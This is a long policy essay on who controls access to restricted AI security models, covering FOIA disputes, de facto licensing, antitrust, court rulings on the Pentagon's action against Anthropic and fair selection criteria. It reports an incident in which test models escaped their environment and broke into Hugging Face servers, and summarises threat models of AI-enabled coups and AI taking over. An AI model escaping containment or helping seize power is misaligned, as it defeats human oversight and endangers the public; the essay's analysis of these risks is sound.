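On 7 August, Protect Democracy, a non-profit organisation that campaigns against authoritarian government, asked four agencies for the records under the Freedom of Information Act, which entitles anyone to request federal records and lists the exemptions under which an agency may refuse. The group wanted the text of the framework, the legal authority for it and the names of the participating companies. It asked for the same records about GOLD EAGLE, a software-flaw clearinghouse that the administration had launched in July under section 2 of the order.

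According to Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), only the National Cyber Director's office answered the request for faster handling within the ten days the law allows, and it said it would need more than 20 days because its resources were limited. The group sued on 1 September. It argued that the case was urgent because each new model goes through the unpublished process and brings a new choice of trusted partners, so records that arrive after a year of litigation would describe decisions that nobody can change. The two sides reached an agreement that month, and the group narrowed its request.

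The government replied on 30 October that it had found 30 records totaling 60 pages and would withhold all of them in full. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) sets out the index that came with the letter.

| Records | Pages | Grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July | 7 | National security; a statute on sharing cybersecurity information; privileged government deliberations |
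| Draft of an executive order on AI security, dated 24 May | 7 | Privileged government deliberations |
| 28 communications to AI companies naming cleared trusted partners | 46 | National security; the same statute; confidential business information |

The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* noted that the refusal came despite the September agreement. Bot Mutiny reported on 6 November that it had found no court ruling on the exemptions.

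The grounds differ in strength. Governments routinely keep drafts and legal advice confidential so officials can speak frankly, and companies have an ordinary interest in protecting their customer lists. The national security claim for the framework is harder to follow. That exemption applies to properly classified information, but when asked about the framework in August, a White House official had talked about things that were unclassified. The government may have classified it later, or the official may have spoken loosely. In either case, the letter said disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security", yet the White House had presented the document to a group of companies in August and, according to Semafor, planned a public event to promote it.

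When asked for records of the legal authority for the framework and GOLD EAGLE, the government pointed to the draft order, which includes a discussion between the National Cyber Director's office and the Justice Department's legal advisers. Withholding that discussion would be normal if a public document stated the conclusion, but the executive order cites no statute for the framework.

### Licensing without a law

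Critics argue that the United States now has, in practice, a licensing system for advanced AI. They include the left-leaning Center for American Progress and Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, who described the framework to Semafor as a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". Their case rests on four premises: the scheme has no basis in statute, it has no public criteria, people it excludes cannot contest the decision, and the government has ways to punish a developer that declines to take part.

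The premise about the statute is correct for the framework but less clear for the June directive. A president needs no special law to invite companies to cooperate. Just Security's essay on the order argues that a mandatory scheme would have needed one, and that courts would quickly have blocked a scheme without it. The directive cited a statute, the Export Control Reform Act, but lawyers dispute whether it applies. The critics are best understood as objecting to the combination, in which a statute that Congress wrote to control exports adds force to an invitation that needs no statute.

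The premise about criteria is hard to dispute. The threshold for a covered model is classified, the framework is unpublished and the order does not define "trusted partner", its central term. In June alone, people used the term for the company that reported the flaw in Fable 5's filters, the infrastructure operators that regained Mythos 5, and the first customers of GPT-5.6. According to Just Security's essay, the law firm A&O Shearman noticed that the order contained no criteria and advised companies to approach the agencies early to improve their chances of selection. The advice was sensible. Organisations had been doing much the same with Anthropic that spring, and they would now lobby the agencies as well.

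The critics are mostly right that selection decisions are hard to contest. The order creates no enforceable rights, and nobody has published an appeal procedure. Joint selection creates a further problem, because an organisation that does not get access cannot tell whether the developer never proposed it or the government removed it from the list, and each can refer complaints to the other. A lawsuit is sometimes possible. Legion LegalTech, a legal technology company, sued over the export directive on 23 June, but it could do so because Commerce had issued an identifiable order that took something away from existing customers. An organisation left off a confidential list has no such order to challenge.

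The last premise turns an invitation into something like a requirement. The government is a large customer as well as a regulator. In February the Pentagon designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after a contract dispute. A federal judge has since found the designation unlawful, according to FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* (2026). The export directive came next, and Commerce can revive it. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* found no clear reason why Commerce had singled out Anthropic's models. A source familiar with the framework told Axios, in *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), that it relies on companies that want to be in the government's "good graces".

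There is no public evidence that the government has punished a developer for declining to join the framework, which did not exist when Commerce acted against Anthropic. The Center for American Progress goes too far when it calls the directive a stark contradiction of the order's disclaimer, since the disclaimer never limited export powers. The Center concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. Still, what happened in June and July is close enough to licensing to be fairly called that. One company refused a request and lost its products within days, and the next company that was asked to delay a launch waited until officials approved.

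Calling this arrangement "licensing" is too generous in one respect. A licensing statute would normally tell applicants what they must show, give them a decision with reasons, and let a court review it. Developers and applicants here carry some of the burdens of a licensing system without those protections, because officially no licence exists.

### Four replies

Whether a developer joins the framework from fear or for advantage, its consent covers only its own interests, so defenders can't answer other people's objections by saying that participation is voluntary. Just Security's essay gives a reason to believe that developers agree willingly, because the leading companies borrow the government's authority, help to write the rules and may keep smaller competitors at a distance. But this would only show that the scheme suits the companies in it. A water utility that applies for early access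 has not agreed to let a developer and the White House decide its application between them.

A second reply is that the process is new. This was a good excuse in June, when the NSA had to build a test, the order set a tight deadline, and officials who had just learned of a possible security problem could not wait for a public consultation. It no longer held once the agencies finished the framework on 31 July. They had a seven-page document and chose not to publish it. If they expected to revise it, they could have published it as a first version, as companies do with their own access rules.

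The third reply is right that the benchmarks have to be classified. A developer that knew the test questions could train a model to fail them and so escape designation, and an attacker could learn which tasks a model does best. Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) contrasts the secret process with the European Union's AI Act, whose criteria for classifying AI systems by risk are public. Developers can plan for public criteria more easily, but they can also evade them more easily. A government has a reasonable case for keeping its test secret if it wants to measure hacking ability accurately, and Protect Democracy does not ask the government to disclose the test.

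This reason covers only part of what the government has withheld.

| Matter | Need for secrecy | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Test tasks and detailed results | Strong | Developers could prepare for them, and attackers could learn from them |
| Exact threshold for a covered model | Moderate | It may reveal what the test measures, but developers near it need to know where they stand |
| Names of recipients | Moderate | Thieves could target their logins, and some are confidential customers |
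| Who can qualify as a trusted partner | Weak | A list of requirements gives away no capability |
| Which officials decide | Weak | The order already names the agencies |
| Legal authority | Weak | Secrecy protects legal advice, not the law that an agency relies on |
| How to object to a refusal | None | An applicant cannot use a procedure that it does not know exists |

The hardest question is whether to disclose recipients' names. Anthropic has named some partners and not others, so reasonable people can disagree about which names should be public. But the government can protect a customer list and still disclose facts about its own decisions, such as how many organisations it approved or rejected and which sectors they work in.

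The response to an accident in July suggests that openness about dangerous capabilities is often practical. Models that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Within about six weeks, according to Protect Democracy's complaint, OpenAI had published a 37-page technical report, and two outside research groups had published their own analysis based on some 1,300 records of the agents' work. A procedure for choosing trusted partners should contain much less that could help an attacker than those publications do. According to Axios, the framework includes no process for companies to report such incidents publicly.

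The fourth reply is that elected officials have a better claim than companies to make these decisions. It is the most important reply because decisions by elected officials would meet the test of authorisation that company programmes fail.

### What an election can authorise

An elected administration has a better claim than a company's staff to decide questions of value, such as whether hospitals should get access before banks. Members of the House had also asked the National Cyber Director for a plan to expand controlled access for "trusted defenders", in a 13 May letter released by Representative Latta's office (2026).

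Although some members have signed a letter, Congress has not passed a law saying who should choose the trusted partners, on what grounds or for how long. Rozenshtein argues that if the government wants to treat models as national security assets that it can switch on and off, Congress will have to set standards and a process. Without a statute, the scheme's authority comes only from the president's election, which is several steps removed from an email clearing a list of customers.

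Secrecy weakens each of those steps. Protect Democracy argues in its complaint that Congress cannot oversee a programme whose terms it has not seen, that courts cannot review decisions they cannot identify, and that the public cannot tell whether officials choose partners on merit or out of favouritism. The government refused to release the framework four days before Americans elected a new Congress on 3 November. Voters who cared about access to these models therefore had almost nothing by which to judge the administration's choices or a candidate's view of them.

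The government may also be publishing less from its own testing. In June, Senator Budd's office (2026) published a letter about reports that the administration had told its AI testing centre, CAISI, to stop publishing its findings. Any such instruction did not cover everything, because CAISI's joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, appeared in July. The framework, however, concerns American models.

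The government also has no mandate from foreigners. A company has none either, but it has less reason to refuse them access because of their nationality.

The government therefore does better on authorisation than Anthropic or OpenAI, though by less than its elected status suggests. It does worse on public rules. Anthropic's programme had serious faults in October, but an applicant for its lower tiers could read the requirements, prepare the documents and know when to reapply. The government reviews applications for the highest tier together with Anthropic, and there is no comparable guide to its part in that review. A local utility can find out which background checks Anthropic wants for the utility's staff, but not what would make its own government regard it as a trusted partner.

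## What can go wrong when a small group decides

A small group that controls access to a model can favour its own business, reward its allies, make honest mistakes or use the model to gain power. Wrongful refusals have happened, and a federal judge has found that the US government retaliated against an AI company. But there is no public evidence that a gatekeeper has refused an applicant to protect its own sales, or that anyone has used a restricted model to seize power.

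### The gatekeeper as seller

Anthropic and OpenAI decide who may use their strongest security models, and they earn money from the organisations they admit. Axios noted in June that both were considering selling shares to the public, which gives them another reason to care which customers they can show investors. This conflict of interest can distort decisions even if everyone involved is honest. A reviewer may sincerely believe that a bank would make better use of a model than a water utility would, partly because the bank is already a customer and the utility is unfamiliar.

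The private lobbying for Mythos Preview probably added to this problem. Security vendors, researchers and operators of critical infrastructure were all scrambling for access. Axios did not report that lobbying changed any decision, and a gatekeeper can learn something useful from it about who needs a model. But lobbying comes mostly from organisations with the staff and contacts to lobby, so the gatekeeper hears much more about the needs of large security companies than about those of a rural hospital.

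Recipients may also compete with the applicants that a gatekeeper refuses. Axios observed that security companies now compete on access to models as well as on talent, data and infrastructure. Cisco, which sells network security products, had access to Mythos Preview in June, while competitors without it had to look for flaws with weaker tools. Anthropic also sells businesses a product that scans their code, so some of the security firms that apply to it are asking a competitor for access.

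An older case suggests that a supplier may act on such interests. In June 2025 Anthropic reduced direct access to Claude for Windsurf, which makes an AI tool for programmers, because of who was expected to own the company. *AI providers have already used their control over access* (Hetzscholdt, 2026) recounts the case, but the text is credited to ChatGPT, so it is weak evidence for the details. The dispute also concerned an ordinary commercial model. Under selective access, a similar decision would be harder to recognise, because the supplier could present it as a judgement about safety.

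The profit motive also helps applicants, because a company that charges for access loses revenue whenever it refuses someone, and the refused applicant may go to a competitor. Commercial interest is therefore more likely to affect who gets access first than to limit how many do. It could even lead a company to admit a high-paying customer with poor security.

### What competition law could do

American law mostly leaves these choices to the companies. As *The Antitrust Duty to Deal in the Age of Big Tech* (2022) explains, a firm acting alone can normally refuse to deal with its rivals. The refusal becomes unlawful under section 2 of the Sherman Act when a dominant firm uses it to monopolise a market by making rivals less able to compete. In the typical case, a monopolist refuses to sell its rivals a technology they need, or sells it only on discriminatory terms, and the rivals ask a court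 to make it sell.

European law has a similarly strict test, from the Court of Justice's 1998 judgment in *Bronner*. LexBlog explains that a dominant firm abuses its position by refusing access only if rivals have no actual or potential substitute and the refusal is likely to eliminate all competition in a related market. Even then, the firm can defend itself by showing an objective justification. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2024), recent rulings apply this test only to outright refusals. A dominant firm that supplies its rivals on bad terms may break the law even if those rivals could manage without its product.

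Antitrust lawyers seem to have published little or nothing on selective access. A security firm that was refused access to a model would probably struggle to win an antitrust case in either the US or Europe. Anthropic and OpenAI both offer specialised security models, and open-weight models follow within months, so it would be hard to show that one company dominates the market or that its model is indispensable. The company could also often plausibly justify the refusal on safety grounds. A firm might have a better case in Europe if a dominant company kept it in a lower access tier while selling a competing product built on the stronger model.

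By default, American antitrust law protects a company's decision to refuse a customer only if the company makes it alone. If Anthropic and OpenAI agreed on whom to refuse, or let existing recipients vote on their competitors' applications, they could lose that protection. Yet gatekeepers have good reason to warn one another about a dangerous applicant. *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Schnabel and Crane, 2026) discusses a bill meant to keep antitrust law from deterring legitimate cooperation on AI security. AI companies have also sought a much broader exemption that would let them slow development together. The Trump administration dismissed that request as an attempt to keep out competitors, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. A law could let gatekeepers share warnings without letting them decide jointly whom to refuse.

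### Rewarding allies and punishing critics

A published requirement makes favouritism easier to see. If every recipient needs a security certificate and an official's friend gets access without one, a competitor can point to the missing certificate. If access instead depends on an undefined status such as "trusted partner", the official can admit an ally and refuse a critic, and both decisions will look like ordinary judgement. Even if the official never refuses anyone, applicants may keep quiet because they think criticism will count against them.

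The conditions for this existed by the end of June. While officials were approving customers for GPT-5.6 Sol, some of the president's allies were blaming Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, for the need for more scrutiny, according to O'Brien's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). There is no public evidence that officials approved or rejected a customer for political reasons, but that is not very reassuring because they keep the list and their reasons secret.

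It can also be hard to tell whose interests someone is serving. Masnick and Gellis (2026) point out that Amazon, which reportedly gave the warning that led to the June export directive, is one of Anthropic's biggest investors. Amazon may simply have reported a danger at some cost to itself, but outsiders have little basis for judging the motives of a company that invests in a gatekeeper, uses its models and advises the government about them.

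### Two courts on the Pentagon's action

The best evidence of retaliation comes from an earlier dispute about military use of Claude. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow all lawful uses of the model. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to drop those too. If it refused, he said, he would either designate it a supply chain risk or treat the model as essential to national security and use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply it.

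On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company. The formal designation followed on 3 March. Anthropic sued on 9 March, and on 26 March Judge Rita Lin suspended all three measures while the case continued.

Lin gave her final judgment on 27 August in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public statements, had given it no proper chance to respond beforehand, and had violated the statute on supply chain risks. She also concluded that the official reasons appeared to be a pretext. The whole justification was a four-page memo, prepared one business day after Hegseth announced the result. The memo included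 a complaint about Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The day after the designation became final, the official responsible for the memo told Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a contract.

The measures affected many others besides Anthropic. More than 100 business customers contacted the company with doubts about working with it. Trade associations told the court that their members feared similar treatment, and 38 employees of major AI companies said the measures could discourage professional debate about AI's dangers. A company that depends on the government for access to a model would have much the same reason to withhold criticism.

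The court worked as a check, and fairly quickly, but it could not restore Anthropic's relationship with the Pentagon. Lin left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier, and by June the Pentagon had completed about two-thirds of its move away from Anthropic, according to MeriTalk. The government also won on some points, including Anthropic's claim that the president had violated the separation of powers. The Justice Department did not immediately answer FedScoop's questions about an appeal. An earlier appeal, against the March injunction, was on hold at the time of the judgment while the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, considered a related case.

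That case concerned a second designation, which the Pentagon had made under a different statute. In April the D.C. Circuit had declined to suspend it. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the court as weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference during a military conflict. The second designation therefore still stood after Lin's judgment, and the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* quotes a Pentagon official as saying that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk".

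On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the second designation, two to one. The majority found "ample support" for it, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*. Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The majority also held that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because the company supported AI regulation, and that Anthropic had received prompt notice and a fair chance to object.

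The courts drew different conclusions from the unpredictability of AI models. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that Judge Neomi Rao, who later joined the majority, called the technology "a fundamental black box" at a hearing in May. Lin noted that the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model, which left only its distrust of Anthropic. If a danger common to all models can justify excluding one company, officials have a lot of room to choose which one.

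Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The petition was still pending on 20 November. That day, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

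Although these cases involve a government rejecting a supplier rather than a gatekeeper refusing an applicant, they show what it takes to prove retaliation. Lin had hostile social media posts, a dated memo and private emails, and Anthropic could afford two lawsuits. An organisation left off a confidential list of trusted partners would probably have no such evidence. Courts can therefore do a good deal about open retaliation, at least where the law does not give officials too much latitude, but much less about quiet favouritism.

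### Wrongful refusals and wrongful admissions

A small group can also be fair and still get things wrong. People who have spent their careers in AI and software know the large software suppliers well, but they may know less about the company that maintains a hospital's old scanners, or about a volunteer whose code runs in thousands of water plants. If everyone in the group has the same gaps in knowledge, discussion will not expose them.

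There is little direct evidence that this has happened. The partners Anthropic named in April were mostly large technology companies, and the June expansion added operators in power, water and healthcare. A group that knew mainly the software industry might have chosen partners in this order, but so might a well-informed group, because fixing widely used software also protects the hospitals that run it.

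Wrongful refusals by a model's filters are better documented. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic worked promptly with its partners and the government to make the model usable for the agency's mission. The agency could easily prove its identity, and the company had strong reason to respond. A small laboratory with the same problem might have given up.

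Mistaken refusals are also easier to notice when people lose access they already had. Three days after the June directive shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5, BanklessTimes' *Cybersecurity Leaders Urge Trump to Lift Anthropic Mythos AI Restrictions* (2026) reported that a group of leading security experts was asking the administration to ease the limits. Existing users knew what they had lost and could protest together. Applicants who never had access to a model do not know what it would have found for them, and they usually do not know who else was refused.

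A wrongful admission is much more visible than a wrongful refusal. If a recipient uses a model in an attack, there may be a victim, a record of the requests and an account that somebody approved. After a wrongful refusal, a hospital may suffer an attack months later without anyone knowing whether the model would have prevented it. The gatekeeper learns only how the applicants it admitted behave, much as a bank sees which borrowers default but not which rejected applicants would have repaid. Reviewers are likely to become too strict if they hear only about wrongful admissions.

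Being strict can still be right if misuse is harmful enough. Suppose admitting a dishonest applicant does 100 times as much harm as admitting an honest one does good. Refusal is then better when the chance that an applicant is dishonest exceeds 1 in 101, or about 1%. If the harm is only ten times the benefit, the threshold rises to 1 in 11, or about 9%. But a gatekeeper that never sees the benefits it prevents will tend to underestimate them and refuse too many people. It could check for this by having a separate team review a sample of refusals, or by admitting some borderline applicants under close monitoring.

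### Exclusive access and coups

The most serious worry is that a small group could use a restricted model to take over a country. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar's *AI-enabled coups* (2025) describes how this might happen. People who seize power have always needed many helpers, such as soldiers to obey orders and officials to run the government. Many attempts have failed because those helpers refused. Sufficiently capable AI could do much of their work, and would remove this protection if it obeyed the people staging the coup.

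The argument involves three dangers: AI systems built to be loyal to an institution's leader, hidden loyalties that nobody else can detect, and exclusive access to powerful capabilities. The third is the most relevant to selective release. If one project gets far ahead in hacking, weapons design, strategy or persuasion, the few people who control it can plan with help that nobody else has. Their opponents may be unable to detect the plan or defend themselves. The project's lead could grow quickly if it also uses its AI to speed up its research.

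Mythos Preview led to some discussion in 2026 of whether a coup had become more plausible. One proposed route is to hack autonomous military systems, disabling some and taking control of others at a decisive moment. Such an attack needs fewer experts if a model can find and exploit flaws by itself. Project Glasswing makes the attack harder by strengthening defences, but it also lets a private company decide who gets those defences early. Anyone planning a coup would have a reason to pressure or infiltrate that company.

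But Mythos strengthens only part of the argument. It makes it easier for a few people to cause serious disruption, but that is not enough to govern a country. Armed forces still rely mainly on people who can disobey, and shutting down a power grid does not make officials carry out the plotters' orders. The advantage was also brief, because open-weight models with strong hacking abilities appeared by November. No one has observed an AI-enabled coup so far, so the concern rests on reasoning about what could happen.

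Another danger, raised in an online comment on *AI-enabled coups*, is that people who used AI to seize power could make it easier for the AI to take over, if it had aims of its own. They would have to trust it with a great deal and could not easily use other people to control it.

### The gatekeeper's own use

Access programmes check outsiders, but the developer's own staff usually get the strongest model first and with the fewest restrictions. In October, for example, Anthropic had a stronger model in-house than the ones it offered to recipients. Some staff need this access to test what a model can do without its safeguards. However, a scheme that vets a four-person security firm but not the developer's executives does little about the misuse that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe.

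There is no public evidence that anyone at Anthropic or OpenAI has used a model to try to gain political power, but if someone did, outsiders would probably have no records showing it. The limits and logs in the government's framework reportedly apply to employees only during the review period, and they do not cover officials who use the model themselves.

In the Pentagon dispute, the government argued that Anthropic might secretly change a future version of Claude to reflect the company's own moral and political views, a fear similar to the worry about hidden loyalties. Lin found no good reason to believe that the company would do this. Anthropic's terms, though, forbade using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, which could help a government entrench its power. Hegseth had told Anthropic that the Pentagon could choose from many other suppliers, which "would never hold any veto power"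 over the department.

The D.C. Circuit's majority held that in a republic the president and the defense secretary must balance the military risks. A private company has no mandate to set defense policy, but a supplier that can refuse a government's requests makes it harder for that government to misuse a model. If the worry is that a small group will abuse exclusive access, having several independent bodies that can stop an abuse matters more than which one has the final say.

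### Wider access and more decision-makers

It makes more sense to give several institutions with different interests access to the model than to release it to everyone. Rival companies, courts' technical staff, security agencies and legislatures, for example, could recognise and resist misuse by one another, although each would need to protect its access from theft. Releasing the model to everyone would end exclusive access, but it would give the same abilities to attackers, including small groups that want to disrupt an election or disable a government.

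The effect of adding reviewers who decide on applications depends on how they combine their votes. Suppose every reviewer wrongly refuses 10% of honest applicants and wrongly admits 10% of dishonest ones.

| Who must approve an applicant | Honest applicants refused | Dishonest applicants admitted |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 10% | 10% |
| Both of two independent reviewers | 19% | 1% |
| All of three independent reviewers | 27% | 0.1% |
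| Any two of three independent reviewers | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| Any two of three reviewers who always agree | 10% | 10% |

Joint selection by a developer and the government resembles a rule that two reviewers must both approve. On these invented figures, that rule prevents nine in ten wrongful admissions but almost doubles wrongful refusals, which go unnoticed. A majority vote reduces both kinds of mistake, but only if the reviewers make their mistakes independently. Three people with the same training who read the same file may make the same mistakes, so they may take longer than one reviewer and still reach the same decision.

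If recipients have a lead of four to seven months over attackers, an extra six weeks of review uses up between a fifth and a third of it.

An additional decision-maker is worth the delay only if they have different information or different interests, and can object without fear. The current arrangement between developers and the White House is weak on both counts. Officials apparently work from the companies' customer lists, which gives them little independent information. And a company that has recently lost its products to a government order is in a poor position to defend an applicant whom officials dislike.

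A second opinion is most useful when the gatekeeper has something to gain from the decision, such as refusing a competitor, removing a critic or letting its own staff use an unrestricted model. It is less useful for admitting a verified hospital to a basic tier, where one competent reviewer should be enough, or for cutting off a recipient who is attacking someone.

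## Fair grounds for choosing recipients

A gatekeeper that cannot admit everyone needs reasons for choosing among honest applicants, and the applicants it refuses should be able to accept those reasons. A hospital can accept losing its place to a power company whose failure would also shut down the hospital, but it has no reason to accept losing it to a company chosen because it spends more on the gatekeeper's products. Adding reviewers will not make a selection fair if they all apply a bad criterion such as spending.

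### The Seattle dialysis committee

In March 1960 Belding Scribner, a doctor in Seattle, and his colleagues fitted a dying patient with a Teflon tube that let them connect him repeatedly to an artificial kidney. Permanent kidney failure had always been fatal, but now anyone who could get regular time on a machine might survive. According to Sanford's *What Scribner Wrought*, the Seattle Artificial Kidney Center opened in January 1962 with three machines, enough for about nine patients.

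The county medical society appointed seven unpaid volunteers to choose the patients: a lawyer, a minister, a banker, a housewife, a state official, a labour leader and a surgeon. Alexander (1962) described their work in *Life* magazine. Doctors first removed applicants they considered medically unsuitable. They advised the committee to exclude children and anyone over 45, but gave it no other guidelines. The members limited the programme to residents of Washington state because state taxes had supported the research, though one of them admitted this was arbitrary. They then weighed each candidate's age, sex, marital status, dependants, income, wealth, emotional stability, education, occupation and future potential.

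Alexander reconstructed one meeting from the members' memories. The members had two places for five candidates, none of whom could survive until another treatment centre opened. They chose an aircraft worker with six children and a small-business owner with three, whose doctor had mentioned that he was active in his church. They passed over a chemist, an accountant and a housewife whose husband could not afford to move the family to Seattle. They also debated which of the candidates' widows would find it easier to remarry.

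Two legal scholars, David Sanders and Jesse Dukeminier, wrote in 1967 that the committee judged people by a "middle-class suburban value system". They conceded that wide discretion might have been justified while the treatment was experimental, but after that they preferred almost any criterion to case-by-case comparisons of social worth. The Los Angeles Times' *Questions of Life and Death* reported that later scrutiny showed middle-aged, middle-class white men had the best chance of acceptance. The minister, John Darrah, told the newspaper that the members were never conscious of a bias, but that a committee like theirs would naturally lean that way. In 1963 a man they had rejected for his age came to a meeting with his lawyer. He was the only candidate they ever met, and they were so shaken that they broke their own rule and admitted him.

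The committee made only some of the refusals. Christopher Blagg, a former director of the centre, estimates in University of Washington Magazine's *UW dialysis innovation remains a life-saving loophole* that it accepted 60 of the 80 medically suitable candidates it considered between 1962 and 1967. Doctors had already excluded many more, since they thought only about one in 50 people dying of kidney disease was suitable. When machines became plentiful, doctors began treating children, older people and patients with other serious illnesses. "Suitability" had therefore been partly a way of rationing. A gatekeeper's minimum requirements, such as certificates or a large security team, can likewise exclude applicants before anyone openly compares them.

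Patients also had to guarantee $10,000 a year for three years. One small town held pancake breakfasts and bake sales to raise the money for a young milkman. A war veteran who did not want his neighbours' charity withdrew his application.

By 1971 state funds, private insurance and donations had grown enough to pay for dialysis for every suitable patient whom doctors referred, and the committee stopped choosing among them. In 1972 Congress extended Medicare, the public health insurance for older Americans, to most people with permanent kidney failure. The programme's cost grew from $229 million for about 16,000 patients in 1974 to $23.9 billion for 437,000 in 2007. Ross (2012), in *God Panels and the History of Hemodialysis in America*, calls it unsustainable and argues for limiting dialysis among frail elderly patients, based on evidence of how much it helps them. Social-value criteria returned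 where money was short. CBHD's *When Will We Ever Learn* describes a South African committee that applied them to 2,442 dialysis patients.

Engineering also helped people whom the selection rules left out. In 1964 the age rule excluded a 16-year-old girl with about four months to live. Within three months, a team of engineers built a machine she could use at home. The machine made treatment cheaper for many later patients, but the project began partly because the team's leader was a friend of her father. Security products that give customers a model's results without direct access to the model similarly help people who are not selected.

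A recipient of Mythos Preview could use it to hurt people, whereas a patient on dialysis took a place that someone else needed but could not hurt anyone with the machine. The Seattle committee seriously considered drawing lots, which would have been a defensible way to choose among suitable patients. The risk of harm would make it reckless to draw lots among everyone who wants a model that writes exploits.

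A gatekeeper can ask how many other people an applicant protects without judging the applicant's own worth. A committee advising the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention drew a similar distinction in 2009, in draft guidance on who should get ventilators in a severe flu pandemic. It rejected judging patients by their overall worth to society. It left open giving priority to essential health workers, who could save others, but only with good evidence that this was necessary and would work. A gatekeeper that ranks applicants by the number of people they protect should have similar evidence, such as how many flaws its earlier recipients have repaired.

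### Seven grounds compared

| Ground | Favours | Leaves out | Could a refused applicant accept it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Need | Likely targets with weak defences | Organisations that can protect themselves in other ways | Yes |
| Number of people protected | Large software suppliers and infrastructure operators | Small countries and specialised systems | Yes, if the count is of additional protection |
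| Ability to use the model well | Organisations with security teams | Schools, small hospitals and local utilities | Only if they get help in another form |
| Security of the recipient | Organisations with strict controls | Volunteers and small firms | Yes, as a minimum requirement |
| Nationality | The gatekeeper's own country and its allies | Everyone else | Only where it affects whether anyone can check or punish misuse |
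| Ability to pay | Large companies | Volunteers, charities and poorer countries | As a way to cover costs, but not to rank applicants |
| Existing business relationship | Customers, suppliers and investors | Newcomers and rivals' customers | For a few weeks in an emergency |

Need and ability often conflict. A rural hospital with old software and nobody to install patches may need protection more than any other applicant but be able to do little with the model. Giving it a login would satisfy the criterion of need without making its patients safer. Need also depends on the alternatives. A bank that already has OpenAI's specialised model needs Anthropic's less than a bank with neither.

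The number of people protected is a reasonable measure, but easy to misuse. If Anthropic turned its figure of 100 million people affected by an attack into a threshold, a power company serving only Canada could never qualify, because Canada has about 40 million people. A simple count also ignores overlap, since the tenth company to search the same operating system for flaws adds less protection than the first to search neglected hospital software. Finally, a count treats all harm alike, although losing clean water is much worse than losing a music account.

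Security is the easiest ground to defend to a refused applicant, because a leak could harm the applicant too. It works best as a minimum requirement, since giving priority for security beyond that minimum would put the richest applicants first. The gatekeeper also needs to keep checking recipients' security after granting access. Justin Beals, who runs the security startup Strike Graph, told SiliconANGLE that access without continuous checks only delays the same risk.

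Charging recipients is fair up to a point, because access to a model is more expensive to provide than a copy of ordinary software. *Cut Off*, Leicht's essay on who will get access to the best models, points out that each new user takes up scarce computing power. A harder question is whether a rich applicant may pay to go first. The lawyer on the Seattle committee asked what the members would do if someone offered to finance the whole programme in return for accepting one candidate, which might save more patients overall. The others would not consider it. A gatekeeper could make a similar case for admitting a bank whose fees would cover access for ten water utilities. The argument would be good if the bank met the same security requirements, displaced nobody and really paid for the utilities, but a gatekeeper that profits from the bank should not be the only one to decide whether those conditions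 were met.

Choosing recipients the developer already works with saves time. The first partners included Amazon Web Services and Google, as Capacity's *Anthropic takes Project Glasswing to critical infrastructure operators in 15 countries* (2026) noted, and Anthropic did not have to find out who they were. Saving that time has some value in the first week after an unexpected jump in capability. Later, an existing relationship is a poor reason to choose a recipient, since a newcomer may be just as safe and protect just as many people. It also gives earlier recipients a lasting advantage, because everyone admitted in one round has a relationship by the next.

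These judgements suggest that a gatekeeper can first exclude untrustworthy or insecure applicants, then rank the rest by need and by how many additional people they would protect, and draw lots when two applicants are too close to separate. The Seattle committee's banker worried about what would happen when two candidates had the same job, income and number of children. A lottery is fairer then than looking for some further difference, because a reviewer's own tastes are most likely to affect the choice during that search.

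### The "credible defenders" argument

One argument against company gatekeepers starts from a criterion that sounds modest, which is to admit "credible defenders" first. The argument has five steps:

1. A company that restricts a model like Mythos Preview decides who can use it to protect infrastructure that governments depend on.
2. Under the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, companies should avoid contributing to human rights abuses and look for such risks in advance, even if someone else would commit the abuse. Helping someone stage a coup would plausibly count.
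3. The company must therefore judge who would use the model to defend people and who would use it against them.
4. This judgement is political. An American company may think first of firms whose products Americans use, while citizens of a smaller country may trust their own government's cybersecurity agency more.
5. A company has no mandate for political judgements of this importance, so a public body should make them.

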